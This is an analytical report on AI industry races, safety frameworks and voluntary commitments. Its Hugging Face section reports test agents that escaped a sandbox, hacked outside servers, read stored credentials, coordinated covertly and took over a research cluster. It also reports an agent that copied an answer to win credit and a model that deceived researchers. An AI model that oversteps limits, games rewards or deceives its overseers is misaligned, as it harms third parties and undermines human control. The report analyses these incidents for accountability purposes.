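The warning about knowledge is the model's most surprising result and one of its least secure, because it assumes that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so that a lead improves a competitor's chances without guaranteeing victory. The two competing states may feel less pressure to cut corners if they learn that they are far apart, and more if they learn that they are close. Unless even a small lead almost guarantees victory, the first effect is stronger, and public knowledge of capabilities is safer than each state knowing only its own.

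Armstrong's teams choose once and cannot react to each other, whereas the two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) can speed up or pause at any moment. Both firms lose all future profits if there is a disaster. They can restrain themselves without government involvement when the shared danger is high, but they race when it is low. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm can build up a bigger lead before its rival notices and responds. This is a reason for companies to be open about their internal models. However, the result concerns slowing down more than doing extra safety work, because the firms choose only how fast to develop, and safety research advances at a fixed pace whatever they do.

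Adding rivals reduces safety work more consistently. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that when the same resources are split among more firms, the firms put less of them into safety and more into speed. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing to build the technology even though its expected value to them is negative.

Companies would also have reason to be reckless even if they weren't trying to beat each other. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) considers three labs that would all lose everything in a catastrophe. A lab that speeds up counts the danger to itself but ignores the danger to the other two, so it goes too fast even if there is no prize for being first. In Gan's illustrative scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% when the labs race for a prize and 6% when they follow the common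 rule that is best for all three. Removing only the prize would reduce the chance from 75% to 12%. Keeping the prize but making each lab count all the danger from its own research would reduce it to 33%.

The 75% is an assumption taken from someone else's worked example, so these numbers are weak evidence of the actual risk. If Gan assumes 25% instead, the prize accounts for a little under half of the difference between racing and the common rule, rather than about two-thirds. Even the 6% is only what would suit the labs, because the calculation leaves out losses to everyone else. A government that counted those losses would presumably want a lower figure.

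### Promises with a penalty

Gan also finds that one lab holding back achieves much less than a rule that binds every lab. Companies might try to create such a rule themselves by making promises to one another. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines when that would work.

In one model, 100 teams meet in pairs and race for a large prize. In each round, a team either takes precautions, which take money and time, or skips them and moves 1.5 times as fast. A team that skips them may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained. Teams tend to copy the strategies that have been most successful.

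When two teams race for a prize without promises or punishment, whether they take precautions depends on the risk of disaster. If the risk is below about 33%, both teams do better by skipping precautions, because the extra speed outweighs the occasional disaster. If it is above about 78%, careful behaviour spreads by itself. Between those figures, teams would do better if they were all careful, but carelessness spreads because a careless team beats a careful one to the prize.

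Han and colleagues then let each pair agree in advance to be careful. Teams can follow five strategies:

- **Quietly careful:** makes no promise but always takes precautions.
- **Openly careless:** makes no promise and never takes precautions.
- **Cheat:** promises to take precautions and never does.
- **Conditional partner:** promises, and takes precautions if the other team has promised too, but never punishes a cheat.
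- **Enforcer:** behaves like the conditional partner, but punishes a team that breaks its promise.

Openly careless teams take over when the risk is low, which is the best outcome for the teams, while teams that are careful without announcing it take over when the risk is high. Enforcers are careful with each other and careless with any team that refuses to promise to be careful, so refusing gives a team no head start over them. They do best in the lower part of the range between low and high risk, where a careless team would otherwise have won.

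Punishment stops cheats from exploiting this arrangement. A cheat moves at a speed of 1.5 while its careful partner moves at 1. If the punishment reduces the cheat's speed by 1, it falls to 0.5 and loses the race. A reduction of only 0.5 would leave it level with its partner, without having to take precautions. Punishing also slows the careful partner. If it loses 0.3, it still moves at 0.7 and beats the cheat, but if it loses 1, it stops completely and the cheat wins. Cheats appear in the model when punishing slows the careful partner this much. An outside institution can punish cheats instead, with similar results and without slowing the careful partner.

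Promises have an advantage over punishing every careless team because teams that want to take a small risk can decline to join. Punishment discourages risk-taking even when the risk is low and speed is worth having, and a regulator would need to know the risk in advance to avoid this.

In this model, though, commitments are voluntary only in that companies choose whether to join; once they do, they must keep their promise. In the version published in 2022, Han and colleagues accept that such commitments are closer to regulation enforced by law than to ordinary soft law. The White House pledge of September 2026 has no announced means of enforcement, so the model offers it little support. California's SB 53 is a closer match because it penalizes companies that break their own safety plans.

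In the model, skipping precautions is worthwhile at low risk partly because a disaster wipes out the careless team's own gains but harms no one else. If outsiders also lost an amount equal to the prize, skipping precautions would be worthwhile only below a risk of about 17%, rather than 33%. If their losses were ten times the prize, the limit would be about 3%.

People don't necessarily behave as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a similar game in pairs. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1, but increased the player's chance of a setback at the end, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game. The researchers expected players to be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. The best predictor of an unsafe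 choice was that the opponent had just made one. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, though the evidence for this was weaker. The researchers looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and volunteers in a short game have much less at stake than a company does. Still, the copying suggests that one careless company could influence its rivals more than a change in the risk would.

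### Where the models disagree

| | Tsoy | Armstrong and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What safety work does to a company's position | Lowers its costs and helps it win sales | Makes it less likely to finish first | Costs money and slows it down |
| Who loses from an accident | The firm using the AI system | Every team | The team that took the risk |
| Effect of more competitors | Mixed | Usually more danger | Not studied, since teams race in pairs |
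| What increases safety | Higher accident penalties, subsidies, strict enough product standards | Less enmity, usually fewer teams | Promises backed by an effective punishment |

Competition can increase safety work in Tsoy's market and usually reduces it in Armstrong's race. Both effects can occur in the same company. When a travel agency's chatbot gives bad advice, the agency and the developer that supplied the model quickly hear about it. If the developer skips a test of whether its model helps with biological weapons, nobody may notice for years, but its rivals will notice at once if it releases a month late. Stronger competition could therefore lead a developer to do more work on everyday errors and less on rare disasters, and its total safety work might even rise. Evidence is needed to establish whether this has happened, because a theoretical model can show only that it would make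 sense.

The models also suggest different remedies. Raising the penalty for accidents works in Tsoy's market because accidents are frequent and the firm survives to pay for them. In Armstrong's race, the teams neglect safety even though they already lose everything in a disaster, so a penalty imposed afterwards would add little. Liability has a similar problem when companies can't pay for the harm they cause. The punishment in Han's model works because it takes effect during the race, before anything has gone wrong, as a legal standard is supposed to.

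An agreement among companies would not be enough even if they all kept it. If the developer and its rival both waited for the extra month of testing, neither would lose customers to the other, but the testing would still cost the developer $60 million more than it saved. Both companies would be better off agreeing to skip the test, and the people who would suffer most from a disaster would not be part of the agreement.

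## Has competition reduced safety work at AI companies?

At least one AI company has said that competition led it to weaken a safety promise. It is harder to show that any company did less safety work because of its rivals. The firmest evidence comes from company policies, because anyone can compare the old wording with the new. Events such as a rushed test or a security failure can show that safety work fell short, but they seldom show why. Insiders often blame competition outright, but they may also want a law that suits their company or be explaining why they left.

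### Policies that mention rivals

The first version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, based its limits on how dangerous OpenAI's own models were. Under that version, published in December 2023, OpenAI could release only models that scored "medium" or lower on a four-level risk scale with safeguards in place. In April 2025, OpenAI added that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025).

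OpenAI can use the clause only if it first confirms that the risks have really changed, announces the adjustment publicly, judges that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keeps its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

There is a reasonable argument for such a clause. If criminals can already get help with a biological weapon from one company's model, a second company's refusals will stop only those who don't know about the first model. But a second unprotected model could still add danger, for instance because it is better at the task, and OpenAI itself decides whether it does. The last condition also allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards considerably. In a hypothetical case where OpenAI's safeguards stop 90% of dangerous requests and those on a rival's new model stop 40%, OpenAI could drop to 50% and still be more protective, so the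 least careful company would influence how careful the others have to be.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of a change unrelated to rivals. OpenAI stopped requiring tests of whether its models could spread disinformation, and said it would address persuasion by limiting political use and investigating misuse. This change reduced required testing, whereas the clause about rivals only permits a reduction later. Since OpenAI has to announce any use of the clause, outsiders should at least be able to tell when it has lowered its requirements in response to a rival.

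Anthropic's change went further. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy set safeguards for each level of model capability. Anthropic said this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up (quoted in PC Gamer). GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the promise to pause as covering both development and deployment.

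Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy now begins with recommendations for the whole industry, followed by a safety roadmap, Risk Reports and rules for outside review of Anthropic's own work. It also has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", which Anthropic kept in the July version.

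The company told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. An executive gave TIME a similar explanation. Semafor reported that a board member wrote that the new system avoided "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi writes that blaming competitive pressure leaves a lot out but "doesn't seem wrong".

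Anthropic's decision to drop its old promise is the clearest evidence that competition has weakened a safety commitment, but it is weaker evidence that competition has reduced safety work. The promise would have forced Anthropic to act only if its safeguards fell behind, so dropping it did not in itself cancel any tests, and the new reports and outside reviews create more work. A company also has a motive to blame its rivals for such a change, because being forced into it sounds better than wanting to avoid losing money. Still, Anthropic drew some criticism for the change and could more easily have left the unused promise in place, which suggests that someone there expected it to matter.

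### Shorter tests at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models for dangers, down from several months. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the testing and linked the change to pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead. Particle.news' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework to Allow Adjustments Based on Competitor Actions* reports that OpenAI drew further criticism for releasing GPT-4.1 without a safety report.

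A company can spend less time on testing without testing less. OpenAI wrote that month that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that it had built automated tests to keep up. If software can run overnight the same thousand questions that once took ten experts two weeks, the company saves almost two weeks and still asks every question. A small update to an existing model may also need less testing than a new model.

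Automated tests are less useful for finding dangers that nobody has thought of. An expert exploring a new model needs time to notice something odd, work out what caused it and try again. OpenAI said it still did expert "deep dives", but a four-day deep dive will probably miss things that a four-month one would find. The reports are therefore good evidence that OpenAI allowed less time, and fair evidence that it did less open-ended testing. They also come closer than most evidence to showing that competition was the cause, since people who knew the process described the pressure. However, OpenAI has not published a record of testing times that would let outsiders check the reports.

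### The Hugging Face break-in

A more serious failure came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models ran as agents inside a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet. They got out by exploiting a flaw unknown to the software's makers, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool.

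In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet from the sandbox, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move around the network. The staff on call decided not to stop the test.

OpenAI also had a tool that could detect what a model was trying to do, but didn't use it on this test. According to *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, a Chinese report by 杨, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated the model. Researchers took about a week to discover the break-in. OpenAI later found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for this kind of behaviour. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program exploited a flaw to access the original, copied the answer and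 received full credit.

OpenAI first called the break-in "an unprecedented incident" and promised a review, but did not settle whether its models had crossed one of its own danger thresholds (Fortune, 2026). It brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its account of events, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to assess the models' behaviour (OpenAI, 2026). In its August technical report, OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The newsletter Obsolete complains that OpenAI did not let the investigators examine a later episode, in which agents took control of a whole cluster of research servers.

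OpenAI did too little safety work here. It could have fixed the sandbox in May, stopped the test in June or turned on the monitoring it already had. This doesn't show whether competition was the reason.

Some people think competition has reduced safety work. A safety employee who resigned from OpenAI wrote that a culture focused on rapid development made failures more likely, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). Obsolete argues that OpenAI's recklessness is connected to its falling behind Anthropic. Justin Cappos, a professor at New York University, says in the university's *What Went Wrong* that competitive pressure leaves companies little incentive to add safety controls on their own.

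The former employee's account deserves the most weight because it comes from someone who worked there. But researchers may also hurry because they are excited or because investors are impatient. Cappos describes an incentive that every AI company faces, but that incentive doesn't explain why the staff on call let this particular test continue. Falling behind can't be the whole explanation either, because models from Anthropic and Meta also broke into real systems during tests, and Anthropic was well ahead of OpenAI in revenue at the time. The leader may feel as much pressure as the company behind it, or all three companies may have misjudged what their models could do. Pachocki's explanation fits the second possibility, though that possibility is also less embarrassing for OpenAI.

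### Asking to be bound

A week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Astral Codex Ten, *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*). The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and five of Anthropic's seven co-founders. More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

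The open letter from frontier lab employees asked for the means to slow down if necessary, not for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, in a statement that Zvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated way to pause in June, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Constantin's *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (2026) reports that Pachocki called for an industry slowdown in early September, on the same day OpenAI reported that its agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a person.

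Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the most detailed proposal. He called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a law that would bind all frontier developers. They would have to assess risks, allow outside testing and have evaluators working inside their companies, and government could block risky training. They would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

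A company can have good reason to ask for a law requiring something it could already do voluntarily, because the law would also bind its rivals. The developer deciding on another month of testing would lose $210 million by waiting alone, but only $60 million if its rival had to wait too. Suppose the developer's leaders would give up to $100 million to make the model safer. They wouldn't wait alone, but they would support a law that made both companies wait.

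Company leaders who refuse to slow down alone may be sincere when they ask for a law. If they are, their requests are also evidence that competition is holding back safety work, because a company that wasn't worried about its rivals could do the work without a law. Agreement among the companies is harder to reach. In the autumn, Altman took OpenAI employees through three proposals for slowing down, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted a "reality check" on how difficult it would be to get every frontier developer to agree.

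### The regulatory capture objection

A company may also want a rule because it would hurt competitors more than itself. Axios reported in December, in *AI leaders beg*, that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The term describes regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to control, often by keeping out new competitors.

The charge is plausible. Suppose risk assessments and outside testing cost every developer $50 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while a newcomer with $200 million would spend 25%. Established companies also have more lawyers and lobbyists to influence the details of safety rules, such as which tests count, and they have valuable sales to protect. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) describes the pressure on frontier developers to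 keep customers from moving to open-weight models, which anyone can download and which can be cheaper to run. A safety rule that was hard for open-weight developers to meet would help frontier developers keep those customers.

But some parts of Amodei's plan would be an odd way to protect Anthropic. Waiting 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model does the most harm to the company that has the model, which would often be Anthropic, because its rivals can use the time to catch up. The plan also covers only frontier developers, so small firms that build products with someone else's model would avoid most of the burden, but newcomers trying to reach the frontier would not.

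A law could also both reduce risk and protect large companies, so proving that Anthropic would profit wouldn't prove that the law was bad. Legislators could judge each part of the law by asking whether it would look worthwhile if someone with less to gain had proposed it. But Sacks's objection does weaken the executives' statements as evidence, because companies that stand to gain from rules on their rivals will say that competition stops them from being careful whether or not it does.

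### Companies that waited

Competition does not always come first. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was slowing model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI gave two reasons in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*: the break-in and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the most dangerous level for hacking in its framework. At that level, OpenAI must have safeguards during development as well as at release.

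Another Chinese report, *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), says that OpenAI had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned run was still on hold. The company also moved many researchers and a lot of computing power to safety research and monitoring. The new monitoring is supposed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity.

OpenAI chose to do more safety work even though it was losing money, behind Anthropic in revenue and under pressure to grow. Its revenue had grown to $6.7 billion in the second quarter, while Anthropic reported more than $11.5 billion, and some of OpenAI's investors were already disappointed.

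In September OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026) reports that in internal tests the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. The Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) links the decision to the wider push in the industry to slow down until safety measures catch up.

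These delays were short. Altman expected the August pause to affect later releases more than the next ones, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and by mid-November it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so customers waited perhaps two to six weeks longer for an improved model. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny after the break-in, including a lawsuit, and might have released GPT-6.1 Astra without that pressure.

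A model that ignores instructions and deceives people is also a bad product, so even a company that cares only about sales may lose less money by withholding it than by releasing it. It would be more impressive for a company to withhold a model that customers would have loved but that posed a rare danger to other people. Anthropic came closer to this in April, when it decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview. Many customers would have paid for the model's skill at finding security flaws, but criminals could have used it too.

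Customers may reward some of this caution, as they do in Tsoy's model. The revenue figures are consistent with that, since Anthropic had both higher sales than OpenAI and a better grade on the Future of Life Institute's index. But Anthropic may have sold more for another reason, such as having models that were better at writing code, and then had more money to spend on safety. Mills notes that some customers see open-weight models as a safer alternative, so customers who want safety won't necessarily buy from the companies that do the most safety work.

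Companies can also improve their reputations by appearing cautious. 刘 quotes some online sceptics who suspected that OpenAI's August pause was marketing, or that "paused for safety" would become a standard excuse for training runs that had gone badly. Outsiders cannot easily distinguish either from a real safety decision.

### Separating competition from everything else

None of this evidence isolates the effect of competition. Since Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, its rivals have become stronger, but its models have also become more capable, its investors have put in far more money and the US government has changed its approach to AI. Any of these changes could have made a promise to pause less attractive. Investor pressure is especially hard to separate from competition, because shareholders would want fast growth even from a company with no close rival. OpenAI and Anthropic are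 both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations in the trillions of dollars, according to Mills. Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment with pairs of players doesn't isolate the effect of competition either, because it varied the risk of disaster rather than the strength of the competition.

A better test would use the dates companies already have for when they began and finished testing each model, and when they learned that a rival was about to launch. Suppose a company normally tested each model for an average of 20 days, but for only 12 when a rival's launch was close. The eight-day gap would be good evidence that competition shortened testing, if the models were otherwise similar. The gap would exaggerate the effect if the company had responded to its rivals by rushing out small updates that needed fewer tests.

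Internal messages would be more revealing, particularly if they showed a manager citing a rival's release date to refuse a request for another week of testing. Some may become public. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and other states have asked the company to preserve its internal documents.

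## Have AI companies kept their voluntary safety commitments?

AI companies have kept some of their promises. Most leading developers published the safety documents they had promised, although some were late and at least two had still published nothing sixteen months after the deadline. Their promises about testing, security and monitoring are harder to judge because outsiders can rarely see the work.

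Companies have made three main rounds of promises to governments: to the White House in 2023, at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and to the White House again in September 2026. OpenAI's pledge of computing power for safety was separate from all three.

### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments were to last until regulation covered the same issues.

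In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the text of the eight commitments, because the White House had not specified how much a company had to do. For example, the commitment to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, became three indicators: whether a company kept the weights in a secure environment, ran a programme to detect insider threats, and limited access to staff who needed it.

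A company received a point if its own public documents showed, by 31 December 2024, that it had met the indicator. Leaks, news reports and outside analyses did not count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (both 67%). No other company scored above 53%, and Apple came last with 13%. The two scorers initially disagreed about almost a quarter of the points, so small gaps, such as OpenAI's one-point lead over Anthropic, mean little.

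| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on what models can do and their risks | 64% |
| Do research on risks to society | 55% |
| Share safety information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Have people attack models to find dangers ("red-teaming") | 35% |
| Use AI to help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
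| Protect model weights | 17% |

The paper is inconsistent about the last figure. Its tables give Palantir full marks for protecting model weights, which would raise the average to 23%. But its text says that no company got full marks and lists Palantir among eleven companies with zero. The overall average is 53% either way.

### What a zero means

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company could have acted and still received one. Suppose two companies both monitor their staff for attempts to steal model weights. One describes its system online and gets the point. The other gets a zero because it keeps its system secret from potential thieves. It may still have kept its promise, since only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything.

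This probably explains some of the low scores for security. Google and Microsoft both got a zero for detecting insider threats, but it is hard to believe that two companies with so many valuable secrets have no system to detect them. Still, Wang and colleagues argue that companies could disclose more without making theft easier, because for each of the three security indicators, at least one company had already disclosed something.

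A lack of public evidence is a stronger sign that a company hasn't kept a promise when keeping it requires publicity. A company that wants outsiders to look for flaws in its models has to tell them that it will pay for what they find. Eight companies scored zero on this commitment, and most of them probably did little to keep it. Salesforce, one of the eight, cited its reward programme as evidence that it had kept the promise, but it didn't say that the programme covered its AI systems.

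### Points for doing nothing new

A high score doesn't show that the commitments produced additional safety work. All 16 companies got the point for reporting what their models can do, which they would want to tell customers anyway. Eight companies got all four points (13% of the total) for labelling AI-generated audio and images, even though their models produce neither.

Companies had also done some of the safety work before they promised to do it. OpenAI had outside experts try to make GPT-4 misbehave before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House to do this kind of testing. Wang and colleagues' automated search for evidence went back to the beginning of 2023, so it could include work companies had done before they signed.

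The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. The first group had slightly longer to publish evidence, but Wang and colleagues suspect that its business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the White House may have started with the companies that were already doing the most. Measuring the effect of the promises would have required scoring the same companies in June 2023, along with similar companies that never signed, and nobody seems to have done that.

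Yes-or-no indicators also don't measure how much work a company did. OpenAI got all three points for red-teaming, and would have got them whether its experts had four days or four months. It also got the point for advancing safety research, even though it had dissolved its Superalignment team seven months earlier. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents child sexual exploitation from being detected. Wang and colleagues chose to credit constructive steps even when a company's other behaviour contradicted them.

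### A deadline in Paris

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were easier to check. Sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. Each framework was to set thresholds above which the company would consider severe risks intolerable, and explain how it would stay below them. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

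Ten of the sixteen companies had published a safety framework by the end of the Paris summit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had frameworks before the Seoul summit, and the South Korean company Naver published one later in 2024. Amazon, Cohere, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Emirati company G42 followed in February 2025.

xAI only just qualified, because its document was a draft. It promised a final version within three months but took about six. Mistral and Z.ai, which signed under its earlier name of Zhipu, still had no published framework when the Future of Life Institute checked in June 2026. The record of the other four signatories (IBM, Inflection, Samsung Electronics and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute) is less clear.

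The timing of these publications is the best evidence that a voluntary commitment changed what companies did. Wildeford, writing from Paris during the summit, listed first frameworks from Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Five companies are unlikely to have chosen the same few days by chance. The European Union was drafting its code of practice at the time, which may have given them another reason to write a framework eventually, but the summit explains the date much better.

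The promise therefore seems to have led companies to write more documents, or at least to write them sooner. It may also have led to more safety work, since a company that has to write down which dangers it tests for may notice one it has missed. But a company could also ask a policy team to describe what the engineers were already doing, and the published framework might look much the same.

### What the frameworks promised

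At the end of 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, scored what 12 frontier safety frameworks committed companies to do. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries with long experience of managing danger, such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, they published the relevant quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

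Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing answer on every criterion would have scored 54%.

| Area | Median score | Score from combining the best answers |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance, such as audits and board oversight | 20% | 75% |

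The scores measure what a company commits to on paper, so Anthropic's 34% doesn't mean it kept a third of its promises. A company could in principle score 100% and ignore its framework, or score 8% and be very careful. The scores also describe the frameworks as they stood in 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its own in February 2026. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural for such a young field.

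The evaluation is directly relevant to the Seoul promise to set thresholds. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Companies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most also scored close to zero for committing to look for dangers that nobody had identified yet. Many companies therefore met the deadline for publishing a framework but did not clearly set the thresholds that were supposed to constrain them.

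Vague wording also makes a promise hard to break. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. A company that promises only to consider a pause can keep its word without ever pausing. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may be more useful for companies' own planning than for helping outsiders hold them to account.

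### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

The most public accusation of a broken commitment was over Google's delay in publishing safety test results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google made the model available on 25 March 2025 without these results. It published a short summary 22 days later, which critics said lacked detail, and a fuller report near the end of April. In August, TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments.

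Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that Gemini 2.5 Pro had gone through rigorous safety checks, including some by outside testers. It had called the March version "experimental" and said it would provide full documentation when the model became generally available.

The disagreement was largely about what counts as a release. Google's approach is defensible, since an early version can change quickly and a report on it may soon be out of date. But members of the public were already using the model, and labeling it "experimental" didn't reduce any danger it posed. If experimental models need no report, a company can delay its reports by keeping the label for longer.

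A late report is also weaker evidence of a broken commitment than a missing test. Google may have done all the necessary testing before 25 March and been slow to write it up. Outsiders could not tell at the time, which is why they wanted the report. The parliamentarians could cite the Seoul promise as a standard, but no official had to decide whether Google had met it, and Google faced no penalty.

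### The accord of September 2026

Less than three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, President Trump and six company leaders signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The company leaders were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which took part in both earlier rounds, did not sign. The document is two pages long, including the signatures, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

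The companies agreed to four "layers of controls and audits", which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes in detail:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It also ensures that its models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
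2. **An internal checking team.** This team ensures that the controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** Someone independent assesses whether the controls are working.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the people running and checking the controls, and make sure that problems are fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards.

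*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had previously promised them. The first layer is the clearest case, since all six companies had already signed at least one earlier round of commitments or published their own safety plans. The other three layers could add more. Seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was also zero. Some of those companies may have had auditors they didn't mention, but an active board committee and an outside auditor would probably be new for at least some signatories.

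The value of those audits will depend on what the auditor has to check. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company sets the intention. Such an audit could have caught the gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters, because Anthropic meant to protect against that danger. It might not have caught the missing monitoring in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI had chosen not to use the monitoring tool, and the auditor would have had to ask whether that choice was sensible.

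Similarly, the developer deciding whether to release on Monday or test for another month could satisfy all four layers and still release on Monday, because none of them specifies how much testing is enough. They also don't require the company to publish the auditor's findings, so the public may never learn that an auditor objected.

The checking team will also need managers who listen to its concerns. According to Duball, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the break-in. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the recent hacking incidents were a reason not to put "so much faith in self-policing". Shri Narayanan, also at the university, was more positive and thought the accord was meant to balance regulation with room for innovation, including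 innovation in safety.

Trump said that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", but the White House announced no penalty for a company that breaks its promise. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that officials from the administration's AI task force have since met the six companies. Besides the deadlines for hiring auditors and setting control standards, the companies now have January dates for board reviews, according to Stan. None of those deadlines had passed as of 6 December, so it is too early to say whether the companies will keep this promise.

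### Which promises can anyone check?

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Joint Commitment, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 in the end | 16 at the summit | 6 |
| Precision | Low: for example, "advancing AI safety research" | High on publishing a framework, lower on what it must contain | Fairly high on who checks the controls, low on how good the controls must be |
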